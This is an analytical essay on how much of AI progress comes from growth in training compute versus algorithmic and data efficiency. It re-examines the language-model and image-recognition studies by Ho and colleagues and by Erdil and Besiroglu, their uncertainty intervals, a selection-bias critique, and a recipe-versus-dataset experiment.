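The best-known shares for algorithms, 5 to 40% in language and 25 to 70% in image recognition, come from comparing pairs of models. In both fields, the share is largest in the earliest pairs and much smaller in later ones. It falls mainly because compute grew far more between some models than between others. The fall is not evidence of a slowdown in research, because both studies assume that algorithms improve at the same rate every year.

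### The two sets of pairs

The language comparison uses six models. The oldest is a recurrent network from 2012 and the newest is Gopher. Ho and colleagues credited larger models, more data and better algorithms with these percentages of the fall in perplexity:

| Older → newer model | Larger models | More data | Algorithms | Algorithms (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 13 | 47 | 41 | 44 |
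| Recurrent network → transformer (2018) | 41 | 26 | 33 | 32 |
| Recurrent network → GPT-2 (2019) | 43 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Recurrent network → GPT-3 | 49 | 32 | 19 | 24 |
| Recurrent network → Gopher (2021) | 48 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| LSTM → transformer | 79 | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| LSTM → GPT-2 | 66 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| LSTM → GPT-3 | 64 | 25 | 11 | 10 |
| LSTM → Gopher | 63 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transformer → GPT-2 | 49 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
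| Transformer → GPT-3 | 57 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| Transformer → Gopher | 56 | 31 | 13 | 13 |

The ends of the 60 to 95% range for the share from compute (larger models plus more data) come from two of the twelve rows. Algorithms are credited with 41% of the progress between the 2012 network and the 2016 LSTM, and 5% between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2. Without those two rows, the range for compute would be 67 to 93%. The twelve rows also aren't independent, since one unusual model affects several of them.

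The published version raises the share for algorithms by eight percentage points between the 2012 network and GPT-2 and by about five between the 2012 network and GPT-3. The other rows change by three points or less. The changes are small because the corrections hardly altered the yearly fall in loss that the formula attributes to algorithms. The same corrections shortened the estimated doubling time of efficiency from 8.4 to 6.1 months because they made extra data less valuable in the fit, so matching a year of better algorithms takes more data.

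Erdil and Besiroglu made the same kind of table for image classifiers, again in percentages:

| Older → newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet50 | 65 | 35 | none added |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 71 | 29 | none added |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 41 | 47 | 12 |
| AlexNet → ViT-H/14 | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 42 | 44 | 15 |
| ResNet50 → BiT-L | 31 | 47 | 22 |
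| ResNet50 → ViT-H/14 | 35 | 43 | 21 |
| ResNet50 → ViT-e | 34 | 41 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 → ViT-H/14 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 → ViT-e | 30 | 42 | 28 |

Algorithms account for 71% of the gain from AlexNet (2012) to ResNeXt-101 (2016), but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to Google's BiT-L (2019). Larger datasets explain a little of this drop. Both models in the first pair were trained on the same number of images, so data accounts for none of that gain. If data's share is excluded from the second pair and the rest is divided between compute and algorithms, algorithms still account for only 33%.

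Two of the paper's figures for the fall in error look wrong. The paper lists an improvement of 24.0 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but the other rows imply 17.6, and there is a similar mismatch for ResNet50. These mistakes probably don't affect the shares, which come from the fitted formula's predictions.

### A short interval and a long one

The shares differ so much because the gaps between the language models, in both release date and training compute, vary widely in Epoch AI's data. The 2018 transformer took 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP to train. GPT-2 came out four and a half months later and took 42 times as much. Gopher came out more than three years after the transformer and took 14,000 times as much.

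Even if algorithmic efficiency doubled steadily every 8.4 months, the share of progress due to algorithms would depend on which model the period ends with. By the time of GPT-2, efficiency would have doubled 0.54 times and compute 5.4 times, so algorithms would have contributed 9% of the 5.94 total doublings. By the time of Gopher, efficiency would have doubled 4.6 times and compute 13.8 times, which raises the algorithmic share to 25%.

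| Pair | Months apart | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer → GPT-2 | 4.6 | 42-fold | 1.5-fold | 9% |
| Transformer → GPT-3 | 20 | 6,900-fold | 5.2-fold | 16% |
| Transformer → Gopher | 38 | 14,000-fold | 24-fold | 25% |
| GPT-3 → Gopher | 18 | 2-fold | 4.5-fold | 68% |

The first three shares rise in the same order as the 5, 7 and 13% in the language table, but they are higher because that table divides the fall in perplexity. The last pair, GPT-3 and Gopher, isn't in the study. DeepMind used only twice as much compute for Gopher as OpenAI had used for GPT-3 a year and a half earlier, so the steady algorithmic progress in the formula accounts for two-thirds of the gain. If the table had included this pair, its shares would not have fit the summary "5 to 40%".

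The GPT-3 rows may be slightly off for another reason. Ho and colleagues date the model to 2021, but OpenAI published it in May 2020. If they used the later date in their calculation, they credited algorithms with at least seven months of progress that hadn't happened yet.

The same reasoning explains the shares for the image pairs. The shares and the fitted coefficients imply that ResNeXt-101 used only about six times as much compute as AlexNet, which was four years older, while BiT-L used well over a thousand times as much as ResNeXt-101, which was three years older. Algorithms had one year less to improve in the second pair, but the pairs differ mainly in how much compute grew.

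The result for the first language pair is less clear. In Epoch AI's list, two LSTM language models from 2016 took 7.5 × 10^15 and 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP, about the same as one from 2012 (1.7 × 10^16). If the models in the study were similar, compute hardly grew in those four years. The study attributes 59% of the gain to scaling, mostly to larger datasets, because it doesn't count repeated passes over the data. If compute was flat, the log-share formula would attribute nearly all of the gain to algorithms.

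Ho and colleagues also think that faster growth in compute best explains the falling share. They cite average compute growth of 9% a year between the transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2% between the 2012 network and GPT-2. These can't be ordinary percentages, since on Epoch AI's figures compute grew about 200-fold a year between the transformer and GPT-3. Compute did grow faster in the later period, but the 9% and 2% figures are unusable.

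Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that compute-saving methods became relatively less important as compute grew. These methods contributed 11 times as much as data-saving ones between AlexNet and ResNet50, but only about 7 times as much between AlexNet and ViT-e. This conclusion needs the same caution, because both kinds of method improve at constant rates in their formula. The ratio falls because of the shape of the curve, on which a model with abundant compute has little compute-related error left to remove. The fall is therefore not evidence of a change in what researchers were discovering.

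### Did the pace of algorithmic progress change?

A formula with a constant rate can't show whether the doubling time changed, so Ho and colleagues tried one with two rates. They added a variable equal to 0 for models published before a certain year and 1 for later ones, which lets the doubling time differ between the two groups. They repeated the test with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

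Progress was faster after the cutoff in all five tests, but the difference was usually marginal and was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also use the tests to argue against two other explanations for the falling share: that advances after the transformer mattered less, and that innovation was slowing in general. If either were true, progress should have been slower after 2018, but the estimate for that cutoff shows slightly faster progress.

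This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the tests lack statistical power. Even with the whole sample, the preprint's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Splitting the sample makes each estimate less certain, so the tests could easily miss a real 50% change in pace. The five results also aren't independent, since neighbouring cutoffs split the models in almost the same way.

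The result for 2017 is hard to interpret. With so few models from before that year, chance could produce a large gap. The transformer also appeared in 2017, and a single jump in efficiency shortly after the cutoff would look like a faster yearly rate, even if progress was equally fast before and after the jump. But such a jump should also affect the neighbouring cutoffs to some extent, and they show little sign of it.

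Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early models for such a test. They considered estimating efficiency separately for each year, but the estimates would have been too noisy. So neither study shows whether algorithmic progress sped up or slowed down before 2023.

### How fast training compute has grown

Published growth rates for training compute cover different sets of models. Ho and colleagues rely on a 2022 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that training compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning began. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Epoch AI's current page on notable models gives 4.4-fold a year in its summary and 4.7-fold in its results (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), based on 428 models released since 2010.

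The largest models have grown slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), or doubled every 5.2 months.

The next table shows compute's share of the growth in effective compute at each rate if efficiency improved threefold a year. The last two rows use possible future rates.

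| Growth in compute | Yearly rate | Doubling time | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 4-fold | 6.0 months | 56% |
| Notable models, older figure | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months | 56% |
| Notable models, current figure | 4.4- to 4.7-fold | 5.4 to 5.6 months | 57 to 58% |
| Frontier language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 59% |
| Frontier models if training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months | 54% |
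| Growth limited by chip sales | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 45% |

The choice of historical rate changes compute's share by only about four percentage points, so long-run averages of this kind are much more stable than the shares for individual pairs of models.

The future rates are more of a concern, because spending can change much faster than chip technology. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. On a log scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

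Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and beyond that length it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods. If training time then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

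Chip supply may eventually slow the growth of the leading companies' compute. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can outpace that for now because, as Epoch AI points out, most of the world's AI compute still belongs to others. Once they have a much larger share, their growth will depend more on total chip production.

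### Signs of slower growth in single training runs

The compute used in the largest known training runs has grown in jumps. In Epoch AI's list, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set a record of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and no model from 2024 exceeded it. xAI then used seven times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra for Grok 3 in February 2025, and ten times as much as Gemini for Grok 4 that July. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, close to the long-run trend despite the pause in 2024.

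Growth may have paused again since then. Epoch AI's summary of its research still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have grown nearly tenfold by December 2026. This suggests slower growth but doesn't prove it, because companies now disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

Company statements about individual models also suggest this. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat this drop in compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says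 the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the small size of its training runs is a poor guide to the size of theirs.

Total compute hasn't stalled. You estimates that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Slower growth in the compute used for single training runs makes the choice of models matter even more. According to Epoch AI's list, OpenAI used only 1.8 times as much compute for GPT-4o as for GPT-4, which was released 14 months earlier. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, algorithms account for 68% of the growth in effective compute between the two. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, compute grew 24-fold in 28 months, and algorithms account for 45%. Someone could therefore argue that either compute or algorithms contributed more by choosing a suitable pair, without changing any of the assumptions.

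### When a share can be carried to another period

Compute and efficiency keep the same shares of growth in effective compute only if the ratio of their growth rates stays the same. If both rates halve, the same progress takes twice as long but the shares don't change.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and may not keep doing so until 2030. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Compute's share of progress might then stay roughly the same, but anyone who took this to mean that algorithms would keep advancing at their old pace would be badly wrong. If algorithms instead keep improving regardless of compute, compute's share falls as its growth slows.

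The upper part of the 60 to 95% range for compute's share can't describe any long period. If efficiency improves threefold a year, compute would have to grow 81-fold a year to account for 80% of the growth in effective compute, and almost 20,000-fold a year to account for 90%. Developers achieved such rates only over short periods, like the months between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2. It is therefore a mistake to apply those shares to a decade of progress or to a forecast, even if every number in the table is right.

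It is safer to carry over the rate of efficiency gains than the shares, and to combine that rate with the growth of compute in the new period. But the rate may not last either. The newer estimates by Ho and colleagues and in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) are well above threefold, and some gains depend on scale. Single innovations can also matter a great deal. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, so a period that includes their introduction will give different results from one that doesn't.

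Changes in the share are easier to interpret alongside total progress. If growth in compute and capabilities both slow, the share for algorithms may rise only because compute contributed less. But capabilities have not slowed recently. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If single training runs have grown more slowly over the same period, something other than their size must have improved faster, whether that was the methods or the amount of compute spent on each answer.

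## How wide the uncertainty is and whether historical data can settle the split

The rate of efficiency gains carries over to a new period better than a share does, but the historical rate is itself very uncertain. The preprint by Ho and colleagues estimates that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If compute doubled every six months, that interval would put compute's share of the growth in effective compute between 43% and 70%. Later intervals are wider, and all of them include an even split. They also leave out some of the most serious ways the estimate could be wrong.

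### How the intervals work

Ho and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew a random sample from their list of language models, in which some models could appear more than once and others not at all. They refitted the formula to that sample, noted the doubling time and repeated this 100 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. With only 100 repetitions, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme refits, so the ends are imprecise.

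This interval assumes that the chosen formula, model 7, is correct. To allow for other formulas, the team pooled the bootstrap results from the ten versions with the best predictions, which gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The preprint's test results show that these ten versions came from only five of the 15 structures, and some differed only in the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. For the published version, Ho and colleagues instead used the best version of each structure, and the interval widened again.

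Anson Ho later recalculated the interval in a newsletter for Epoch AI and got 1.5- to 64-fold a year, or doubling times of about 20 and 2 months. The next table converts each interval into a share, using the log-share formula and a six-month doubling time for compute.

| Estimate | Interval | Doubling time of efficiency | Yearly gain | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, model 7 | 95% | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8- to 6.3-fold | 43 to 70% |
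| Preprint, ten best versions | 95% | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 1.6- to 256-fold | 20 to 75% |
| Published, model 7 | 95% | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 1.8- to 32-fold | 29 to 71% |
| Published, across structures | 90% | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 1.4- to 133-fold | 22 to 79% |
| Recalculated on updated data | 95% | 2 to 20.5 months | 1.5- to 64-fold | 25 to 77% |

The published version by Ho and colleagues mostly reports 90% intervals, which makes it hard to see how much the uncertainty grew after the preprint. For model 7, its 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months looks about as precise as the preprint's 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published 95% interval is 2.4 to 14.8 months, so its upper end is about six times its lower end, compared with about three times in the preprint. The intervals are also labelled inconsistently, with 1.7 to 22.5 months given as a 95% interval in the main text and roughly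 the same range given as a 90% interval in the abstract. The abstract is probably right, because an appendix gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same estimate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave policymakers a range of two- to sixfold a year, which is close to the narrowest interval in the table.

### How likely it is that compute contributed more than half

Compute and algorithms contribute equally when algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as compute, which here means fourfold a year. Every interval in the table includes that rate, but the intervals differ in how likely they make it that compute contributed more than half. If the logarithm of the doubling time is normally distributed, the preprint's interval for model 7 gives a chance of roughly 85%. The published interval gives about 50%, because its median of 6.1 months almost equals compute's doubling time of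 six months. If compute instead grew 17 million-fold in nine years, as in the published chart, that 50% rises to about 75%.

The fastest rates in the table are not credible as averages over nine years. At a doubling time of two months, efficiency would have doubled 54 times between 2014 and 2023. The formula assumes the same gain for models of every size, so it implies that a developer in 2023 could have matched a 2014 model trained with 10^18 FLOP with only about 55 operations. At 1.5 months, the figure falls below one operation. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the fast end and say they report it for transparency. Ruling out these rates would raise the lowest plausible share for compute, but it wouldn't exclude an even split.

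A bootstrap also doesn't account for errors that affect the whole sample, because every resample draws on the same dataset and uses the same assumptions about how progress works. Correcting the data moved the main estimate by more than two months, and changing how the formula counts repeated text moved it further. The shares in the table treat the growth of compute as known, which leaves out another source of uncertainty.

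### Compute and time rose together

The intervals are wide mainly because newer models usually also used more compute, which makes the split hard to estimate. As a simplified example, suppose a typical model used 10^17 FLOP in 2015 and 10^20 FLOP in 2020, and the loss fell by 1.0 in between. Each row below accounts for that fall exactly.

| Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Fall in loss per year | Doubling time of efficiency | Compute's share |
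|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.104 | 5.6 months | 48% |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 9.0 months | 60% |
| 0.24 | 0.056 | 15.5 months | 72% |

The effect of compute differs by only 20% between the middle row and its neighbours, but the doubling time ranges from under six months to over fifteen. The doubling time depends on the effect of compute divided by the effect of a year. If a fit overestimates the effect of compute, it has to underestimate the effect of a year to match the same trend, and both errors push the ratio in the same direction. The spread in this invented example is about as wide as the preprint's actual interval.

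Only models that depart from the trend can distinguish between the rows. Depending on the row, a 2020 model trained with 10^17 FLOP would have a loss 0.52, 0.40 or 0.28 below that of the 2015 model. Adjacent predictions differ by 0.12, while the language-model formula is typically off by 0.22 for a single model. One such model is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the rows, and researchers had few reasons to train models with outdated amounts of compute and publish the results.

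The actual formula is harder to fit than this example because it has separate yearly gains for parameters and for data. In the preprint, the interval for the yearly coefficient is −0.058 to 0.032 for parameters and −0.002 to 0.080 for data. Both include zero, so neither gain is statistically significant on its own.

But the two errors largely cancel in the sum. If they were independent, the interval for the combined growth rate of efficiency would run from roughly −0.4 to 2.1 a year in natural logarithms, which includes zero, or no progress. The preprint's actual interval is equivalent to 0.58 to 1.85. The evidence that algorithms improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what form the improvement took. Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate stayed more stable.

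A larger sample would have narrowed the uncertainty, but might not have excluded an even split. The width of a bootstrap interval shrinks with the square root of the number of models. If the true doubling time were 8.4 months, a sample about three and a half times as large, or around 800 similar models, would probably have been enough to exclude an even split. If it were 6.1 months, the split would be about even, so collecting more models would not exclude it.

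### Rival formulas that predict almost equally well

Many of the formulas do about equally well in cross-validation, so it does little to show which is best. In the preprint, the test error (the mean squared error on models left out of the fit) is 0.0486 for model 7 and 0.0485 for model 10, and the best versions of most other structures are between 0.049 and 0.054. Formulas with no algorithmic progress do worse, with errors of about 0.065.

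Including algorithmic progress in the formula lowers the typical error in predicting one model's loss from 0.255 to 0.22, or by about 14%. This is enough to show that methods improved, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how fast.

The case for model 7 weakened after Ho and colleagues corrected the dataset. In the preprint it had the second-lowest test error of the 15 structures. In the published table it has the eleventh-lowest, although it is fifth in a chart in the same paper. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but model 10, which doesn't yield a single rate of progress, is now clearly ahead, with a test error of 0.042 against 0.047.

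Two other results in the published table deserve more attention than they get in the text, because they bear on whether innovations help more at larger scales:

- Model 13, which gives transformers different scaling exponents from other models, has a lower error than model 7 at every penalty setting. The text still says that model 7 does better, which was true in the preprint.
- Model 14, in which progress only changes the exponents, has an error of 0.051 without a penalty, down from 0.063 in the preprint. With any penalty its error is still about 0.064, so the better result may be fragile.

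A formula with no yearly progress but separate exponents for transformers has an error of 0.057, compared with 0.063 without the separate exponents. Adding them closes about 40% of the gap to model 7. This fits the small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It also suggests that a smooth yearly rate describes past progress poorly.

The most awkward alternative is the version that uses only total compute. Its doubling time of one to five months would put compute's share at 14 to 45%. It gives such fast progress because its fitted exponent for compute is only about 0.004. With an exponent that small, doubling compute barely lowers the loss, so a year of better methods is equivalent to many doublings. In the preprint, this version had a test error of 0.72, about 15 times that of model 7. In the published table, the error is only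 0.055, which is worse than most of the alternatives but better than any formula that leaves out algorithmic progress. The published text still describes its predictions as far worse than those of every other model.

Ho and colleagues are probably still right to reject the formula that uses only total compute, since the balance between parameters and data varied by more than five orders of magnitude in their sample. But little of their statistical argument against it remains. Later studies of benchmark scores also relate capability to total compute, which makes the formula seem less strange. Using total compute is more defensible for recent models, whose developers know roughly how to balance parameters and data.

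### Several solutions for image recognition

The image-recognition study had a related problem, because very different coefficients could fit its data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the likelihood (the probability of the observed results under a given set of coefficients) as having several peaks that are far apart.

Researchers usually calculate a margin of error from how sharply the likelihood falls around one peak, which leaves out the other peaks. Erdil and Besiroglu considered such margins unreliable and used a bootstrap instead. Depending on the formula, 2 to 5% of the resamples ended up at a different peak, which greatly inflated the standard errors. They added starting assumptions to the final formula, which stopped resamples from ending up at a different peak but made the result depend partly on those assumptions.

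The interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency in images is wide, from 3.55 to 25.4 months. If compute doubles every six months, that range implies that compute contributed 37 to 81% of progress. The intervals for images and language overlap so much that the difference between "mostly compute" in language and "about equal" in images could be due to chance.

### Whitfill's argument about selection bias

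All these intervals describe random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In a research note from August 2025, Whitfill describes an error that a larger sample would not reduce. The language-model formula leaves out differences between developers' methods, but developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If the quality of their methods affects that choice, the formula mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute.

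To show this, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by leaving out the floor and assuming that the model is so large that only data limits its performance. The loss is then:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

D is again the amount of data, and the new term, ε, measures how far a developer's methods are above or below the trend for that date. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If developers with more data also have better methods, the fit attributes the effect of both to data, an error economists call omitted-variable bias.

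The direction of the bias depends on how ε and D are related among models of the same date:

- If developers with more data have better methods, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress.
- If developers with more data have worse methods, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

The proof assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data helps, that methods improved, and that any negative relationship isn't too strong. The first three assumptions are hard to dispute.

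The result also has a simple consequence for the split, which follows from rearranging Whitfill's equations. Let k be the amount by which ε rises, on average, when ln D is higher by 1 among models of the same date. Then:

estimated β = true β × (1 + k)

estimated share of scaling = true share of scaling × (1 + k)

If k is 0.25, a developer with ten times as much data has methods that are 1.8 times as efficient (10^0.25), and scaling's estimated share is a quarter too high. The last condition in the proof is that k is greater than −1.

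### How large the bias could be

Whitfill tested the argument on simulated data. The simulation used the actual dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues, but generated the losses with efficiency growing at a known rate of 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. For each of a series of correlations between ε and ln D, from −1 to 1, Whitfill generated 1,000 sets of data and fitted the equation without ε.

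| Correlation between methods and data | Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | Doubling time | Estimated share of larger datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months | 85% |
| 0 (no bias) | 45% | 18 months | 68% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months | 51% |

The growth rates are from the note, and the other two columns follow from them if the rates are treated as logarithmic. Together, the two biased results imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year and that k was about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other. With a negative correlation, a true doubling time of a year and a half would be estimated as nine months, close to the preprint's main estimate.

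Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers' methods differ. The standard deviation of ε in the simulation, half of the average gain since the reference year, is an assumption rather than a measurement.

However, much less bias than this would change the answer. If the same relationship holds for compute, the preprint's share of 58% would fall to one-half if developers with ten times more compute had methods about 1.4 times as efficient. It would rise to two-thirds if their methods were less efficient by a factor of about 1.35. These differences are small compared with the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between more and less efficient models, even if errors in the data explain part of that gap.

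### The ninefold overestimate

Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias by comparing the data exponent of Ho and colleagues (0.04) with the one from controlled experiments (0.37). The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated rate about nine times slower. The doubling time would rise from 8.4 to 76 months, and compute's share from 58% to 93%.

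Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it is too simple. Selection changes both the yearly coefficient and the exponent, but the calculation adjusts only the exponent. If selection alone had lowered the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, k would be −0.89. A developer with ten times more data than its rivals would then have methods nearly eight times less efficient than theirs. With datasets growing 2.6-fold a year, the equations would also imply that the efficiency of methods had been halving about every 11 months. That is absurd, so something else must explain much of the gap between the exponents.

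One possible explanation is that model 7 sets the floor of the loss to zero. If the loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.9, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for their own data, only the remaining 1.1 can shrink. An exponent of 0.37 for that part would appear as about 0.14 for the whole loss. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because a version of the model with a floor gave similar exponents. But the estimated floor in that version was close to zero on the main benchmark, so it didn't test a realistic floor. Ignoring the floor would lower the yearly coefficient along with the exponent, so it wouldn't necessarily bias the estimated rate of progress much.

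### Which direction is more likely

Whitfill finds it hard to say which way the bias goes. Organisations with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make algorithmic progress look too slow. On the other hand, a company with better methods may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset and have little reason to collect more, while a competitor with worse methods has to make up for them with scale.

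The direction of the relationship may have changed. Before 2020, a few well-funded laboratories trained the largest models and also developed many of the best methods, so a positive relationship seems plausible. Recent examples suggest a negative one. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 used a lot of compute for their performance, while DeepSeek and, by its own account, Anthropic used less for theirs. Negative selection could also partly explain why compute had a weaker effect and shared progress looked faster among the larger models in the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

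If the recent relationship is negative, the newer estimates of six- to sixtyfold a year are more likely to be too high than too low. The Rosetta Stone study avoids much of this problem by estimating the effect of compute within a family of models, which share the same methods. Mertens and colleagues gave each developer its own effect, which removes constant differences between companies but not differences between one company's models.

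### Anson Ho's response and the proposed remedies

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts the criticism and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks efficiency improves several times over each year, partly because different methods all suggest rapid progress and he doubts this is a coincidence. He also cites the similar pace in computer vision and figures from AI companies.

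That agreement is reassuring about the general picture but not about the split between compute and algorithms. Most of the methods rely on models that developers chose to train and release, so they could share a bias. The estimates also agree only loosely. Across the pre-training estimates that Ho collected, the error bars on algorithmic progress run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which would put compute's share anywhere from 20 to 94%. Ho rules out very slow algorithmic progress, but either compute or algorithms could still be the main contributor.

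Whitfill proposes two remedies. One is to run experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves, so that neither depends on the other. The other is to find what economists call an instrument, an event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their methods. A delay in chip deliveries might qualify, since it would leave a company with less compute for reasons unrelated to its research. But a company short of chips may also work harder on efficiency. The delay would then change both its compute and its methods, and couldn't be used to separate their effects.

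Experiments are more promising than historical data because they can test combinations that the historical record lacks, such as an old method trained with a modern amount of compute. Without such combinations, adding more released models to the data would make the estimates more precise but not necessarily more accurate. Ho suggests repeating the small-scale experiments with more compute.

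## Whether the part not due to compute is algorithms or data

Most of the published estimates count every gain that scale doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data. If one developer removes spam from its training text, another improves its network design, and each then needs half as much compute, these estimates show the same algorithmic progress for both. In the language-model study, Ho and colleagues count more text as scaling and better text as algorithmic progress, but their formula can't separate better text from better use of text.

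Better data can't explain every gain. Hernandez and Brown trained all their image classifiers on the same photographs, and the compute needed to match AlexNet still fell 44-fold. But developers of language models choose their own training text, and they have changed it a great deal.

### Millidge's case for data

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what is called algorithmic progress is data progress, and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, knows of no better argument for this position.

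Millidge thinks few recent methods made a large difference on their own. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage, after the main one, on selected text, and both depend heavily on the data. He thinks smaller changes, such as the new optimiser Muon, matter much less. Over the same period, developers moved from nearly unfiltered web pages to carefully filtered text, and then to synthetic text, which other models generate to teach particular skills.

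Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks. However, training a model of the same size on more text also takes more compute, which weakens the comparison.

Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion. A critic replies that AI companies spend much more on researchers and experiments, and guesses that holding each company's spending on expert-made data at about $100 million a year would slow progress by less than 25%. Neither point settles how much progress came from better data, because companies can also improve data by filtering web pages, which takes research and compute rather than paid experts.

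Millidge admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. Ho finds the case for synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the argument, but isn't convinced that they explain the size of the gains, because some studies that try to exclude both still find very fast progress. To test the question directly, Millidge suggests training old and new architectures on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

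### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes cover architecture, optimiser and training settings, and range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of web pages that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model.

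Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget. All the models used the same tokeniser and were trained on passages of the same length. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by their loss on one text, because the loss would depend on how closely that text resembled each model's training data. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

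| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly efficiency gain | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Better model recipe | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both together | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

(The 15-fold total comes from compounding the yearly rate over six years.)

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models, which is the ratio of the two multiples. In logarithms, the gain from data is 1.9 times as large and makes up 66% of the two gains combined.

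Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A model with one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. A better dataset therefore raises the score by roughly the same amount with any of the recipes, and they conclude that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent.

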